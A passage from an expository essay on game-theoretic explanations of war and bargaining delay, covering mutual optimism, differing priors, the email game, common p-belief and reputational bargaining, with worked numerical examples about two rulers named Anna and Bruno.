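In a simplified version of their example, the sets overlap in another way. Suppose there are three situations, with chances of 2, 3 and 2 in 7, and Anna would win only in the second. In the first situation, she considers the first and second possible. In the second, she knows the truth. In the third, she considers the second and third possible. She never puts her chance of winning below 3 in 5, although she would win only 3 times in 7, because she weighs the same favourable situation against each bad one separately. Bruno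 knows only the overall odds and correctly puts his chance at 4 in 7. If a fight costs each of them 5 units instead of 20, Anna expects at least 55 from fighting and Bruno expects about 52, so both prefer fighting to an even split.

Fey and Ramsay also show that any game between agents who share a prior but misread their evidence is equivalent to a game between agents who read it correctly but have different priors, and vice versa. They consider the choice between the two descriptions largely a matter of taste, but they prefer to describe agents as misreading evidence because this partly explains where the disagreement comes from.

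### Can one side impose peace?

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar objected that the theorem rules out war by letting one side impose peace on terms that the other finds worse than fighting, and that it has little to do with optimism.

Suppose Anna and Bruno have no secrets and are equally likely to win a fight, and the settlement gives her 80 units and him 20. A fight is worth 30 to Bruno, so he would rather fight. But under Fey and Ramsay's rules, Anna can keep the peace by choosing the settlement, which Bruno then has to accept. Slantchev and Tarar give an example of the same form and conclude from it that peace should require the consent of both sides, as war does in Fey and Ramsay's model.

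They raise a similar objection to the hotline. If Anna is content with things as they are and can always prolong the talks, she never has a reason to concede. Bruno can't fight without her consent, so he can't credibly threaten her.

Fey and Ramsay's theorem resembles earlier results in economics, which show that private information alone can't make two people with a common prior trade a risky asset if both understand that they are about to do so. Slantchev and Tarar think a crisis is too different from a trade for the comparison to be useful. Unlike a trader who declines a deal, a ruler who declines to fight may have to give something up. Traders also want to hide good news, whereas strong states want to show their strength to get better terms, and weak states want to imitate them.

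They illustrate this with a handshake that starts either a trade or a war. A trader who holds out her hand must think the trade will favour her, but a ruler who does so may be bluffing, hoping the other side will give way. Standing firm therefore reveals less in a crisis than in the dice game.

Slantchev and Tarar argue that optimism leads to war through the actions it prompts, such as making risky demands or sending costly signals. Suppose that Bruno's chance of winning is either 30 per cent (weak) or 70 per cent (strong), and only he knows which. If Anna makes a final demand, she does best to risk a fight when she thinks the probability that he is strong is below one half. Slantchev and Tarar would call her optimistic then, and they would call Bruno optimistic when he is strong. By these definitions, Anna and Bruno fight exactly when both are optimistic.

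### Fey and Ramsay's replies

Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, called that conclusion "essentially tautological", because the threshold for Anna's optimism is the point at which she starts to make risky demands. Oddly, the definition also means that greater optimism can make fighting less likely. If Anna puts the probability that Bruno is strong at 40 per cent, they fight 40 per cent of the time, but if she puts it at 10 per cent, they fight only 10 per cent of the time. Fey and Ramsay also doubted that Bruno could be optimistic at all, since he knows the true odds. They proved that the conclusion fails if he is even slightly uncertain about Anna's strength.

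Fey and Ramsay had already responded to the complaint about imposed peace in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011). They defended their original conditions as a thought experiment, designed so that optimism on both sides ought to decide whether there is a war. They then dropped the disputed condition and let either side start a war on its own. They called a side optimistic if its private information alone makes it prefer fighting to the settlement.

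In one of their examples, each side is equally likely to have poison gas, gas masks or neither, and only that side knows which. The table gives Anna's percentage chance of winning.

| | Bruno has gas | Bruno has masks | Bruno has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna has gas | 50 | 30 | 90 |
| Anna has masks | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Anna has neither | 10 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose a fight costs each side 5 units and the settlement is an even split. A side with either gas or masks wins about 57 per cent of the time on average, so it expects about 52 units from a fight, more than the 50 from settling, and is optimistic. But in the only equilibrium, a side attacks only if it has gas. Masks help only against gas, and an opponent with gas will attack anyway. If Anna has masks, her decision therefore matters only when Bruno has no gas, and then the odds are even and a fight isn't worth its cost. So two sides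 with masks remain at peace even though both are optimistic. A side with gas attacks an opponent with neither gas nor masks, even though that opponent is pessimistic.

In another of their examples, neither side is optimistic. Each side has a one-in-three chance of having a hidden weakness. A sound side, meaning one without the weakness, beats a weak side 65 per cent of the time, and otherwise the odds are even. A fight costs each side 10 units, and the settlement is again an even split. A sound side wins 55 per cent of the time on average, so it expects only 45 from a fight, compared with 50 from settling. But if it expects a sound opponent to attack, its own choice matters only when the opponent is weak, and attacking a weak opponent is worth 55. In this equilibrium, all sound sides attack, and war occurs in eight cases out of nine. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody attacks.

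Fey and Ramsay prove that if either side can start a war and the settlement is fixed in each situation, any equilibrium in which war occurs and neither side randomises includes some wars without mutual optimism. They compare this to the light in an office that two students share. Both may be there when it is on, but either could have switched it on alone.

The 2016 paper extends the argument to bargaining with a final offer. When both sides have private information about their strength, a proposer who is slightly stronger than she might have been has reason to demand more to show it. Some of these demands lead to war, even if her chance of winning is tiny at every strength she might have. Fey and Ramsay conclude that war depends on how strong a side is compared with what it might have been, and that the side need not be confident of victory.

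Slantchev and Tarar seem right that a state can rarely impose peace on whatever terms it likes, and private information can cause a war through the risky demands they describe. But Blainey's argument suggests a somewhat different situation, in which both sides knowingly choose war over an available settlement because each expects to do better by fighting. Fey and Ramsay's theorem still rules out that choice for fully rational agents with a common prior.

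### Different priors

Without a common prior, the proof fails at the step that adds the two sides' winnings. Anna and Bruno weigh the possible situations differently, so her average winnings and his need not total 100. Each can be 75 per cent sure of winning, and this can be common knowledge between them. Bruno's willingness to fight doesn't make Anna doubt her own estimate, because she already thought he was overconfident.

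Alastair Smith and Allan Stam model war along these lines in *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004). Two states fight a series of battles over forts, and they start with different beliefs about who is likely to win each battle. Both see the results, so their beliefs gradually converge. They can settle once the remaining disagreement is too small to make further fighting worthwhile.

Suppose, for example, that Anna and Bruno each start with a belief equivalent to having fought four skirmishes and won three. Both judge their chances in an all-out fight from these records, so each starts at 75 per cent and they can't settle. They then fight two real skirmishes and win one each. Each now counts four wins out of six and is 67 per cent sure of winning an all-out fight. Each therefore needs about 47 units to settle, so both would accept an even split.

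They can also settle if one of them wins both skirmishes, though on different terms. If Anna wins both, she counts five wins out of six and needs about 63 units, while Bruno counts three out of six and needs 30. Before the skirmishes, each expected the results to move the other's estimate closer to their own, which may be why they were willing to fight.

*The Common Priors Assumption* (Fey and Ramsay 2006) is a comment on Smith and Stam's article, and Smith and Stam replied in the same issue. The later proof that different priors are equivalent to misread evidence narrows the formal gap between the two approaches, but it doesn't show whether agents with different priors are rational.

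### Optimism that does no harm

Muhamet Yildiz showed in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003) that optimism need not delay an agreement, even when the parties have different priors. In his model, chance decides who makes the offer in each round, and the players disagree about how likely each of them is to be chosen. They know each other's beliefs, and they can't fight. If one rejects the other's offer, they wait for the next round.

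In an extreme case, Anna and Bruno are each certain of making every future offer. As in Rubinstein's game, a unit received one round later is worth 0.9 units now. If there are only two rounds, whoever makes the second offer can keep everything. Both therefore expect to get 100 in the next round, which is worth 90 now. No division of 100 gives both of them at least 90 today, so they wait.

If there is no last round, they agree immediately. Suppose Anna makes today's offer. Bruno is sure that he will make tomorrow's, but he knows that Anna will be equally sure of making the one after that. He will have to compensate her for giving up that chance, even though he thinks she is mistaken. So he expects to get 52.6 units tomorrow, which is worth 47.4 today. Anna offers him 47.4 and he accepts.

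The division is the same as in Rubinstein's game. Making an offer is worth only about 5 units more than receiving one, so the players' disagreement about who will make offers matters little. Yildiz proved more generally that players agree immediately if they will remain sufficiently optimistic for long enough, and eight rounds are enough in this example.

This doesn't help when Anna and Bruno are both optimistic about a fight. An offer is worth something only if the other side accepts it, so Bruno's confidence reduces what Anna can expect from making one. But she can start a fight without his consent, so if she is 75 per cent sure of winning, she expects 55 units from it however confident he is.

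### Is a common prior part of rationality?

One argument for including a common prior is that a disagreement should have a reason. If Anna and Bruno have seen the same evidence and reason equally well, it is hard to see why either should trust their own prior over the other's. Fey and Ramsay's equivalence result gives this argument some support, since it shows that different priors lead to the same behaviour as errors in handling evidence.

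Another argument against allowing different priors is that an analyst who can choose Anna's and Bruno's priors separately can explain almost any fight. As long as fighting costs each of them less than 50 units, the analyst can make both so confident that no division satisfies them. The same worry led Myerson to limit appeals to ignorance. But different priors can still have testable consequences. In the skirmish example, the disagreement has to shrink each time the two sides fight.

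On the other side, the axioms behind expected utility require only that an agent's preferences be consistent. They imply that she has some probabilities, but they don't determine which ones she should start with. Economists have argued about this for decades, including in a 1998 exchange between Faruk Gul and Aumann. Dekel and Gul's doubts about a common prior between governments also support this side. The equivalence result can too, because if the two descriptions fit the same behaviour, the behaviour alone can't show that anyone has made an error.

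The choice matters less when the parties share more evidence. After a hundred skirmishes, Anna's and Bruno's different starting points would leave their estimates only about 2 percentage points apart, far too little to prevent a settlement. But two great powers may have fought each other only once or twice, with weapons that neither uses any more, so they would have much less evidence to bring their beliefs together.

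If rationality means only maximising expected utility, two rational agents can fight even when they have no secrets and their disagreement is common knowledge. If the definition also requires a common prior, at least one of them must be irrational, though it might be impossible to tell which.

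## What if both sides know the facts but not what the other knows?

Two people can both know a fact without either knowing that the other knows it. Suppose fever has weakened Anna's army. She knows this, and so does Bruno, who has a spy in her camp that she doesn't know about. They agree about the odds, the costs and the prize, so neither is too optimistic about a fight. But Anna doesn't know that Bruno knows about the fever, and that alone can be enough to start a war.

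### A bluff that meets a spy

*What the Enemy Knows* (Chadefaux, 2018) models disputes of this kind. State A knows whether it is weak or strong. State B may know too, but A can't tell whether B does. A makes a demand, and B accepts it or fights.

Suppose Anna and Bruno are in dispute over 100 units, and a fight would cost each of them 10. Anna would win 30 per cent of the time if she is weak and 70 per cent if she is strong, so Bruno expects a net gain of 60 units from fighting a weak Anna and 20 from fighting a strong one. Both know that there is a one in four chance that Anna is weak and a one in five chance that Bruno has a spy.

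1. If they are never to fight, a weak Anna must demand no more than 40, because a Bruno with a spy would rather fight than accept less than 60.
2. A strong Anna expects 60 from fighting, so she must get at least 60 in a settlement, even from a Bruno who has no spy.
3. A weak Anna could copy the strong Anna's demand. Four times in five Bruno has no spy and gives her at least 60. Otherwise he fights, and she expects 20. Bluffing is therefore worth at least 52 on average, which is better than 40.

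So a weak Anna would bluff, and every equilibrium involves some risk of war. In one equilibrium, Anna demands 70 whether she is weak or strong. A Bruno without a spy expects 30 from a fight, so he accepts. A Bruno with a spy accepts if she is strong and fights if she is weak. They fight in one dispute out of twenty, and only when both of them know exactly how weak she is. (In another equilibrium, a weak Anna never bluffs, but only because a Bruno without a spy fights more than half the time when she demands 80.)

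If both knew that Bruno had no spy, Anna could demand 70 without risk. If both knew that he had one, she would ask for 40 when weak and 80 when strong, and he would accept. They could also avoid a fight if he had a spy four times out of five, because a weak Anna would then expect only 32 from demanding 80.

Further rounds of bargaining may not prevent war, even though they let Bruno refuse a bluff and wait for a better offer. In a supplement, Chadefaux considers two rounds and three kinds of Bruno. A gullible Bruno is fairly sure that Anna is strong, a sceptical one is fairly sure that she is weak, and a third is undecided. To rule out war, a weak Anna must be certain to make a modest demand in at least one round. She won't do so in the first, when she might still be facing a gullible Bruno. She will do so in the second only if both the gullible and the undecided Bruno would have accepted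 her first demand. But if those two are likely enough, she does better with a high first demand that only the gullible one accepts, followed by a slightly lower one that the undecided one accepts. A sceptical Bruno refuses both demands, and they fight.

Even an unlimited number of rounds may not be enough, because Bruno won't wait forever. If a weak Anna would win 40 per cent of the time, he expects 50 from fighting now. She could credibly leave him at most 70 later, since she could get 30 by fighting. If each round of delay again shrinks a payoff by a tenth, that 70 is worth 51 to him after three rounds and 46 after four, so he waits three rounds at most. Chadefaux calculates that four kinds of Bruno may then be enough to rule out a peaceful equilibrium.

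Bruno could also tell Anna that he knows she is weak. Chadefaux argues that this changes nothing, because a Bruno without a spy would want to say the same. That argument seems less decisive in the example above. If Bruno makes the claim falsely, he gains 30 units if Anna happens to be weak and backs down to 40. But if she is strong, she knows he is guessing and can hold out for 80, so he loses 10. He has one chance in four of guessing right, so on average he breaks even. An honest exchange could therefore prevent the fights, but only if a Bruno without a spy tells the truth when he would do equally well by lying.

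### Delay between a buyer and a seller

The same kind of doubt can prolong a negotiation. In *Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*, Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005) studied a seller who keeps naming prices until a buyer accepts one. Both lose from delay, and both know that a sale is worthwhile because the seller has no use for the object. Earlier economists had shown that if the buyer's valuation is the only secret and the seller can change her price quickly, they trade almost at once, because the buyer knows she will cut her price after a refusal.

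Feinberg and Skrzypacz added the possibility that the seller has discovered the buyer's valuation. Say that Bruno values the object at 100 or 40. Anna either knows that he values it at 100 or thinks the two values equally likely. A Bruno with the high valuation thinks it equally likely that she knows and that she doesn't. Now suppose they always traded without delay:

- An Anna who knew would hold out for nearly 100 and soon get it.
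- An Anna who didn't know could copy her. She would soon get nearly 100 from a Bruno with the high valuation, and could still sell to the other for 40.
- A Bruno with the high valuation could briefly pretend to have the low one. If Anna didn't know better, she would soon cut her price to about 40 and he would gain 60. He gives this a probability of one half, so he expects at least 30.

When the object is worth 100 to Bruno, Anna would get about 100 and he would expect 30. They can't share 130 units from a sale that creates 100, so they must sometimes waste part of the value by waiting. In the equilibrium that Feinberg and Skrzypacz construct, a seller who knows the buyer's valuation raises her price toward it step by step. A seller who doesn't know it sometimes imitates her, so the buyer sometimes refuses to pay until he is sure that the seller knows. A buyer and seller can therefore waste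 time even when both know the valuation.

This result depends on the better-informed Anna being certain that Bruno's valuation is high. If she is only 99 per cent sure, the delay vanishes as her offers become more frequent, because repeated refusals eventually make her doubt it. The proof also restricts what Bruno may believe after an unexpected offer. Without some restriction, he could treat every high price as evidence that Anna doesn't know his valuation, and she would have to ask for little even if she did know it. Feinberg and Skrzypacz argue that the case of a fully informed seller is worth studying in its own right. A seller who has seen the buyer's accounts might come close to certainty, but most negotiators probably have some doubt.

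### The email game

A single gap in what one side knows about the other causes the trouble in both of those models. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that two players can fail to cooperate even when they have many layers of knowledge about each other. The numbers here come from a version in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017), with the payoffs multiplied by ten.

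Suppose Anna and Bruno have settled their dispute but both keep troops because a hostile neighbour may be about to attack. If the neighbour has gone home, each gains 10 units when both disarm. Whoever disarms alone loses 20 units to the other's soldiers, who keep what they loot. The table gives the payoffs when the neighbour has gone home, with Anna's first.

| | Bruno stays armed | Bruno disarms |
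|---|---|---|
| Anna stays armed | 0, 0 | 0, −20 |
| Anna disarms | −20, 0 | 10, 10 |

If the neighbour is still there, whoever disarms loses 20 whatever the other does. The two cases are equally likely, and only Anna finds out which is true. If the neighbour has gone, her computer automatically sends a message to Bruno's. Each computer confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Anna and Bruno each see how many messages their own computer has sent, and then decide whether to disarm.

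If their rationality is common knowledge, they reason as follows:

1. If Anna's computer has sent nothing, she knows that the neighbour is still there, and she stays armed.
2. If Bruno has received nothing, either the neighbour is still there or the first message got lost. The odds are ten to one that the neighbour is there, so he stays armed.
3. Suppose Anna's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, which had a 10 per cent chance, or it arrived and Bruno's confirmation got lost, which had a 9 per cent chance. She therefore gives 10/19, or about 53 per cent, to her own message having failed. In that case Bruno has received nothing and stays armed. Even if he would disarm in the other case, she would lose about 6 units on average by disarming, so she stays armed.
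4. Suppose Bruno has received one message, confirmed it and heard nothing more. He gives the same 53 per cent to his confirmation having failed. In that case Anna is in the position described in step 3 and stays armed, so he does too.

The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. After seventeen messages, both know that the neighbour has gone, both know that they both know it, and so on for several more layers. They still keep their troops and together give up 20 units. If the neighbour's departure were common knowledge, disarming together would be an equilibrium.

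However reliable the computers are, each player thinks it more than 50% likely that the last message it sent was lost. This is because a confirmation can get lost only if the original message has arrived, so the original is always slightly more likely to be the one that failed. To disarm, each player would need to be two-thirds sure that the other will. *Faulty Communication* shows that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and in some arrangements with more than two players.

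### How far small doubts can reach

In the email game, a remote worry about the neighbour keeps both sides armed. A different remote possibility can make both disarm.

Suppose both know that the neighbour has gone, but a foreign power may be paying 30 units to anyone who disarms. The chance is again one half, and only Anna learns the truth. Her computer now sends the first message if the power is not paying, and each message has a 60 per cent chance of getting lost. If the power is paying, disarming is best for each side whatever the other does, so Anna disarms if her computer has sent nothing. If Bruno has received nothing, he thinks the payments are likely and disarms too. If Anna's computer has sent the first message but received no reply, she thinks there is about a 71 per cent chance that the message got lost and Bruno will disarm. This is more than the two-thirds she needs, so she also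 disarms. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

After many messages, Anna's beliefs are almost the same in the two stories. She knows that the neighbour has gone and that nobody is paying, she knows that Bruno knows this, and so on. The stories differ only in the layers of belief beyond the last confirmed message. But she has to stay armed in the first story, even if 60 per cent of the messages get lost there too, and she has to disarm in the second.

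Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, built a similar pair of games and proved a general result. If a player could rationalizably choose a strategy in a model with finitely many types, an analyst can make it her only rationalizable strategy by changing her beliefs very slightly, or only at very high layers. It stays the only one after further small changes. The proof assumes that each action would be the best choice in some conceivable situation, whatever the others did.

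In the simultaneous demands over 100 units, Anna and Bruno could each ask for 60 and fight. If they make their demands in whole units and the theorem's assumption holds, some beliefs arbitrarily close to common knowledge of the game force Anna to demand 60, and similar beliefs force Bruno to do the same. Other beliefs, just as close, force both to demand 50. An analyst who can't check every layer of the parties' beliefs can't tell which case applies. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that she can rely only on predictions that hold for every rationalizable strategy. If so, she can't predict peace just by assuming that the parties will choose an efficient equilibrium. Their paper *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* extends the result to games without a last round.

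The conclusion depends on what counts as a small change. Before anyone sent a message, the foreign power had an even chance of paying, so at that point the second story is very different from a game in which everyone knows that nobody pays. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris required such possibilities to be unlikely from the start. Under their approach, a remote chance of danger can still make both sides stay armed, but a remote chance of payment can't make both disarm. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many real situations have no earlier stage, only the beliefs that people hold now, which echoes Dekel and Gul's doubts about priors between governments. The theorem's assumption also in effect removes all common knowledge about payoffs. In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta (2013) argues that this test is unnecessarily demanding in many settings.

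### Approximate common knowledge

A mediator can get Anna and Bruno to disarm, even with unreliable messages. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose he writes to each of them separately when the neighbour leaves, and each letter has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. If Anna gets her letter, she is 90 per cent sure that Bruno got his. If Bruno disarms when he gets his letter, Anna expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 units from disarming, so she disarms too. They do better this way than they would after seventeen emails, even though neither knows that the other knows the neighbour has left.

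Common p-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989, explains the difference. Liang (2022) writes in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* that a fact is common p-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. This definition replaces certainty with high probability but keeps every level of beliefs about others' beliefs.

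When both letters arrive, the neighbour's departure is common belief at the 90 per cent level. In the email game, where each message has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, that level never rises above about 47 per cent, however many messages get through. If Anna gets no reply, she puts the chance that her first message arrived at only 9/19, and this limits every later layer of beliefs about beliefs. Disarming requires a level of two-thirds, so the extra messages don't help.

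By this standard, players with almost common knowledge can behave much as they would with common knowledge, but many layers of certainty don't count as almost common knowledge. The idea also fits the dispute with the spy. If Anna is weak and Bruno has a spy four times out of five, her weakness is common belief at the 80 per cent level whenever he has one, and she has no reason to bluff. If he has a spy only one time in five, the level is 25 per cent, which is the probability Bruno gives to her being weak when he has no spy.

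### Giving up common knowledge of rationality

Lederman draws a different lesson from the email game. He finds it absurd that two generals who have exchanged seventeen messages about an attack should tell their queen they weren't ready yet. Each step of the reasoning behind that answer uses another layer of knowledge that the players are rational, so he proposes dropping the assumption that these layers go on forever.

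Lederman's model starts with one irrational type. Suppose Bruno has received one message and confirmed it. He thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Anna is rash and will disarm after sending a single message, even though she should expect to lose by it. If she is not rash, he expects her to disarm only if his confirmation arrived. Disarming is worth 3.7 units to him on average, so it is rational for him to disarm. A cautious Anna who has sent two messages, and thinks she may be facing this Bruno, now has reason to disarm as well. Two players can therefore both be rational, both be certain that the other is rational, and still disarm after two messages each, provided they are not certain that the other is certain of their own rationality. Lederman can move this doubt up to any finite layer of beliefs about beliefs.

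Lederman compares common knowledge of rationality to the assumption in physics that objects are points. Both assumptions simplify the mathematics and often give the right answer, but that doesn't make them true. He argues that a person can be rational without being certain that anyone else is.

This makes cooperation possible after a few messages, and the players who cooperate can still be rational. But it drops part of Myerson's definition of intelligence, because his players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. It would also do little to stop a weak Anna from bluffing, because her bluff doesn't depend on a long chain of reasoning. Doubts about rationality help here, but in bargaining they can give a player a reason to hold out.

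### Messages that are slow but certain

Common knowledge can also fail when every message arrives. Suppose that Anna's message takes either one or two seconds and Bruno doesn't know when she sent it. After two seconds, she knows that he has it. But he may have only just received it, in which case he can't rule out that she sent it one second ago and is still unsure. A second later he no longer has that doubt, but a similar one remains at the next layer of what each knows about the other. There is always another layer, so the message never becomes common knowledge.

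Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) argue in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that the difficulty arises because the usual definition implicitly requires everyone to come to know the fact at the same moment. Their new definition instead ties each person's knowledge to an event, such as sending or receiving a message. When Anna sends the message, she knows that Bruno will know the fact when he receives it. When Bruno receives it, he knows that Anna knew this when she sent it, and so on. Under this definition, a letter sent by carrier pigeon can create common knowledge even if it takes seven or eight hours, provided that the pigeon always arrives.

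In one example, two generals want to attack at sundown, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary to the other, a trip that takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. By the usual definition, the good conditions aren't common knowledge before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But the first general can safely start preparing when she sends the emissary, and the second when the emissary arrives, and the new definition counts this as common knowledge.

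Gonczarowski and Moses also prove a version of Aumann's agreement theorem for their definition, so small uncertainties about timing don't bring back the disagreements Aumann ruled out. Their definition supports the ordinary assumption that people who have heard the rules of a negotiation, or the terms of a treaty, have common knowledge of them. They note that it doesn't help in the email game, where a message may never arrive. It also doesn't help with Bruno's spy, because it is the same as the old definition when nobody's knowledge changes over time.

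## What if one side might be irrational?

Doubt about the other side's rationality lets two rational players cooperate in Lederman's version of the email game, but a similar doubt in bargaining can make two rational players hold out against each other for years.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a reputation for being reasonable doesn't always help a negotiator. If Bruno believes that Anna will never accept less than 60 of the 100 units, he does best to let her have 60. A rational Anna would therefore like him to mistake her for someone that stubborn. But he can't make this mistake if their rationality is common knowledge.

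Three papers published in 1982 showed how much can change without that common knowledge. David Kreps and Robert Wilson wrote one, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts wrote another, and all four wrote the third. The first two dealt with a puzzle about a chain store. Suppose a chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open. The chain would rather share a town than fight a price war. It will share the last town because there is no later rival to deter. A price war in the 19th town therefore can't deter the 20th rival, so the chain shares that town too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

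Now suppose there is a small chance that the owner fights every rival regardless of cost. A rational owner will fight an early rival so that later rivals keep suspecting this. The early rivals expect this and stay away, so a little doubt about the owner's rationality can prevent fights. "Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma" found a similar effect when two players repeat that game a fixed number of times. If one of them might be someone who always copies the other's last move, both can cooperate until near the end.

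### One stubborn bargainer

Myerson brought the idea to bargaining in his 1991 textbook. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky 2020) describes his model, in which two players take turns making offers and one of them has a small chance of being a type who always demands a certain share and never accepts less. If both players are patient, the player who might be this type gets almost all of that share, regardless of which one is more patient.

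Say that Anna might be obstinate about 60 units, while Bruno is certainly rational:

1. Bruno can always end the dispute by giving Anna 60 and keeping 40. He puts this off only if he thinks she may soon accept less.
2. Each time she holds out, he becomes more convinced that she really is obstinate. Eventually he gives in, so there is a latest date at which he will do so.
3. Shortly before that date, even a rational Anna won't accept much less than 60, because she has only a little longer to wait. Bruno therefore gains nothing by waiting for her to weaken, and he gives in earlier.

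The same reasoning applies to the earlier date. If offers follow each other quickly, Bruno gives in almost at once, even if the chance that she is obstinate is tiny. When only one side's rationality is in doubt, he therefore gets about 10 units less than he would from an even split, but almost nothing is wasted.

### Two bargainers who might be stubborn

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, let both sides be possibly obstinate. Suppose Anna and Bruno each have a 1 per cent chance of being a type who always demands 60, accepts 60 or more, and rejects anything less. Both know these chances, and both are in fact rational. Neither gets anything while they disagree, and each discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. They can't settle the dispute by fighting, only by waiting. (A fight worth 30 wouldn't tempt a rational player anyway, since she can get 40 by giving in.)

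Anna and Bruno both start by asking for 60. If Anna asked for 50 instead, Bruno would know that she was rational while she still had doubts about him. She would then be in the same weak position as Myerson's player who is known to be rational, and would get about 40. Revealing that you are rational amounts to conceding, so each imitates the obstinate type and waits for the other to give in. Economists call this a war of attrition.

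Neither can plan to concede on a date that the other could predict. If Bruno knew that Anna would give in tomorrow, he would wait for it, and if she knew that he was waiting, she would rather give in today. In equilibrium each concedes at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding and waiting:

- Anna can have 40 units now. Waiting costs her 10 per cent of that a year, or 4 units a year.
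- If Bruno concedes while she waits, she gets 60 instead of 40, a gain of 20.
- If he concedes at a rate of λ a year, waiting gains her 20λ a year on average. This equals her cost of 4 when λ is 0.2.

At that rate, Bruno has about an 18 per cent chance of conceding in any year that begins with the dispute unsettled. More generally, if Anna demands a, Bruno demands b, and her discount rate is r, he has to concede at a rate of r × (100 − b)/(a + b − 100). Anna's rate follows from the same formula with the roles reversed, and here it is also 0.2.

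Conceding immediately is one of Anna's best choices and gives her 40, so her expected payoff is 40. Bruno's is also 40. Together they expect 80 of the 100 units and lose the other 20 to delay. They wait about two and a half years on average, and about one dispute in seven lasts more than five years.

Obstinate players never concede, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely he is to be obstinate. If Bruno hasn't given in after 10 years, Anna puts the chance that he is obstinate at 7 per cent. After 20 years her estimate is 55 per cent, and after 23 years she is certain, because any rational player would have conceded by then. The dispute continues past that point only if both players are obstinate, in which case they never agree. This happens in one dispute out of 10,000.

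Abreu and Gul show that both sides must become certain at the same moment that the other is irrational. Suppose Bruno would become certain about Anna first. A rational Bruno would concede at that moment. A rational Anna would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly beforehand to collect the larger share, so Bruno could not become certain about her at that moment. Because of this requirement, the contest has only one equilibrium, whereas an ordinary war of attrition between players known to be rational has many.

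### A loss that doesn't shrink with the doubt

The calculation of the 20 lost units does not use the chance that a player is obstinate. That chance determines only how long the contest can last, while the rate of concession depends on the players' demands and patience. The contest can last at most 11.5 years if the chance is 10 per cent and 69 years if it is one in a million, but most disputes end long before then.

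If there were no chance of obstinacy, Anna and Bruno would be back in Rubinstein's game and would settle immediately on a nearly even split, so even the smallest doubt wastes a fifth of the prize. Their rationality is initially common p-belief with p at 99 per cent, which was enough for the two players who disarmed after receiving a mediator's letters. It isn't enough here because a long silence can turn a slight doubt into a strong one, and each player can prolong the silence on purpose.

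### When the two sides differ

Unequal reputations reduce the waste. Suppose Anna's chance of being obstinate is still 1 per cent but Bruno's is 4 per cent. If they conceded at equal rates, Anna would become certain that Bruno is obstinate after 16 years, and he would become certain that she is after 23. For both to become certain at the same time, Anna has to concede at the start with a probability of 75 per cent. If she doesn't, Bruno raises his estimate of the chance that she is obstinate to 4 per cent, and the contest proceeds evenly. Bruno now expects 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 units and Anna expects 40, so their expected joint loss is only 5.

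Unequal patience can reduce the waste further. If Bruno's discount rate is 5 per cent and Anna's is 10, she needs to concede at a rate of only 0.1 to keep him waiting, while he still has to concede at 0.2 to keep her waiting. Holding out is therefore stronger evidence of obstinacy when he does it, and she again has to make up the difference by sometimes conceding at the start. If each side has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate, she does so nine times in ten.

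The table shows how many units they lose, measured by the expected payoffs of rational players who both demand 60. Anna's discount rate is always 10 per cent, and the two sides are equally likely to be obstinate.

| Bruno's discount rate | Chance of obstinacy 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 per cent | 12.6 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 per cent | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

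Abreu and Gul prove that the top row is a special case. If both chances of obstinacy shrink toward zero at comparable rates, the waste disappears unless some pair of obstinate demands creates a tie, as 60 and 60 do between equally patient players. Two demands tie when a side's discount rate, divided by what its demand leaves for the other, is the same for both sides.

This theorem describes a limit, and the middle row shows that outcomes can be far from that limit. Two sides that are almost equally patient still lose an eighth of the prize when each has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate. Many rivals are probably about that close in patience, and a 1 per cent chance of obstinacy seems modest.

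The theorem holds with few obstinate types, but having many determines how the players divide the units. Suppose there is a type for nearly every possible demand, and the chances of obstinacy again shrink together. In the limit, each player's share is the other's discount rate divided by the sum of the two. If Anna's rate is 10 per cent and Bruno's is 5, she gets a third and he gets two-thirds. She can secure her third by imitating a type who asks for slightly less than that. If Bruno then insisted on 70, say, he would have to concede at once. If every possible demand is within 1 unit of some type's demand, the loss is at most about 4 units. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, points out that the limiting division is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash derived from general principles without modelling the offers.

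It is also the division in Rubinstein's game when the players take turns at equal and very short intervals. But Rubinstein's result depends on the timing. If Anna had to wait twice as long as an equally patient Bruno to make a counteroffer, she would get only a third of the prize, even if both waits lasted seconds. Abreu and Gul prove that such details stop mattering once both sides might be obstinate and both can make offers frequently.

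*Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* extends the model to disputes that have an outside way to settle them and in which the parties can sometimes issue an ultimatum.

In that 2021 paper, a party with a justified claim uses an ultimatum to force a decision by a court, an arbitrator or a war, and a party without such a claim sometimes bluffs. When justified claims are very rare, the two sides again agree at once.

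### Where obstinate players might come from

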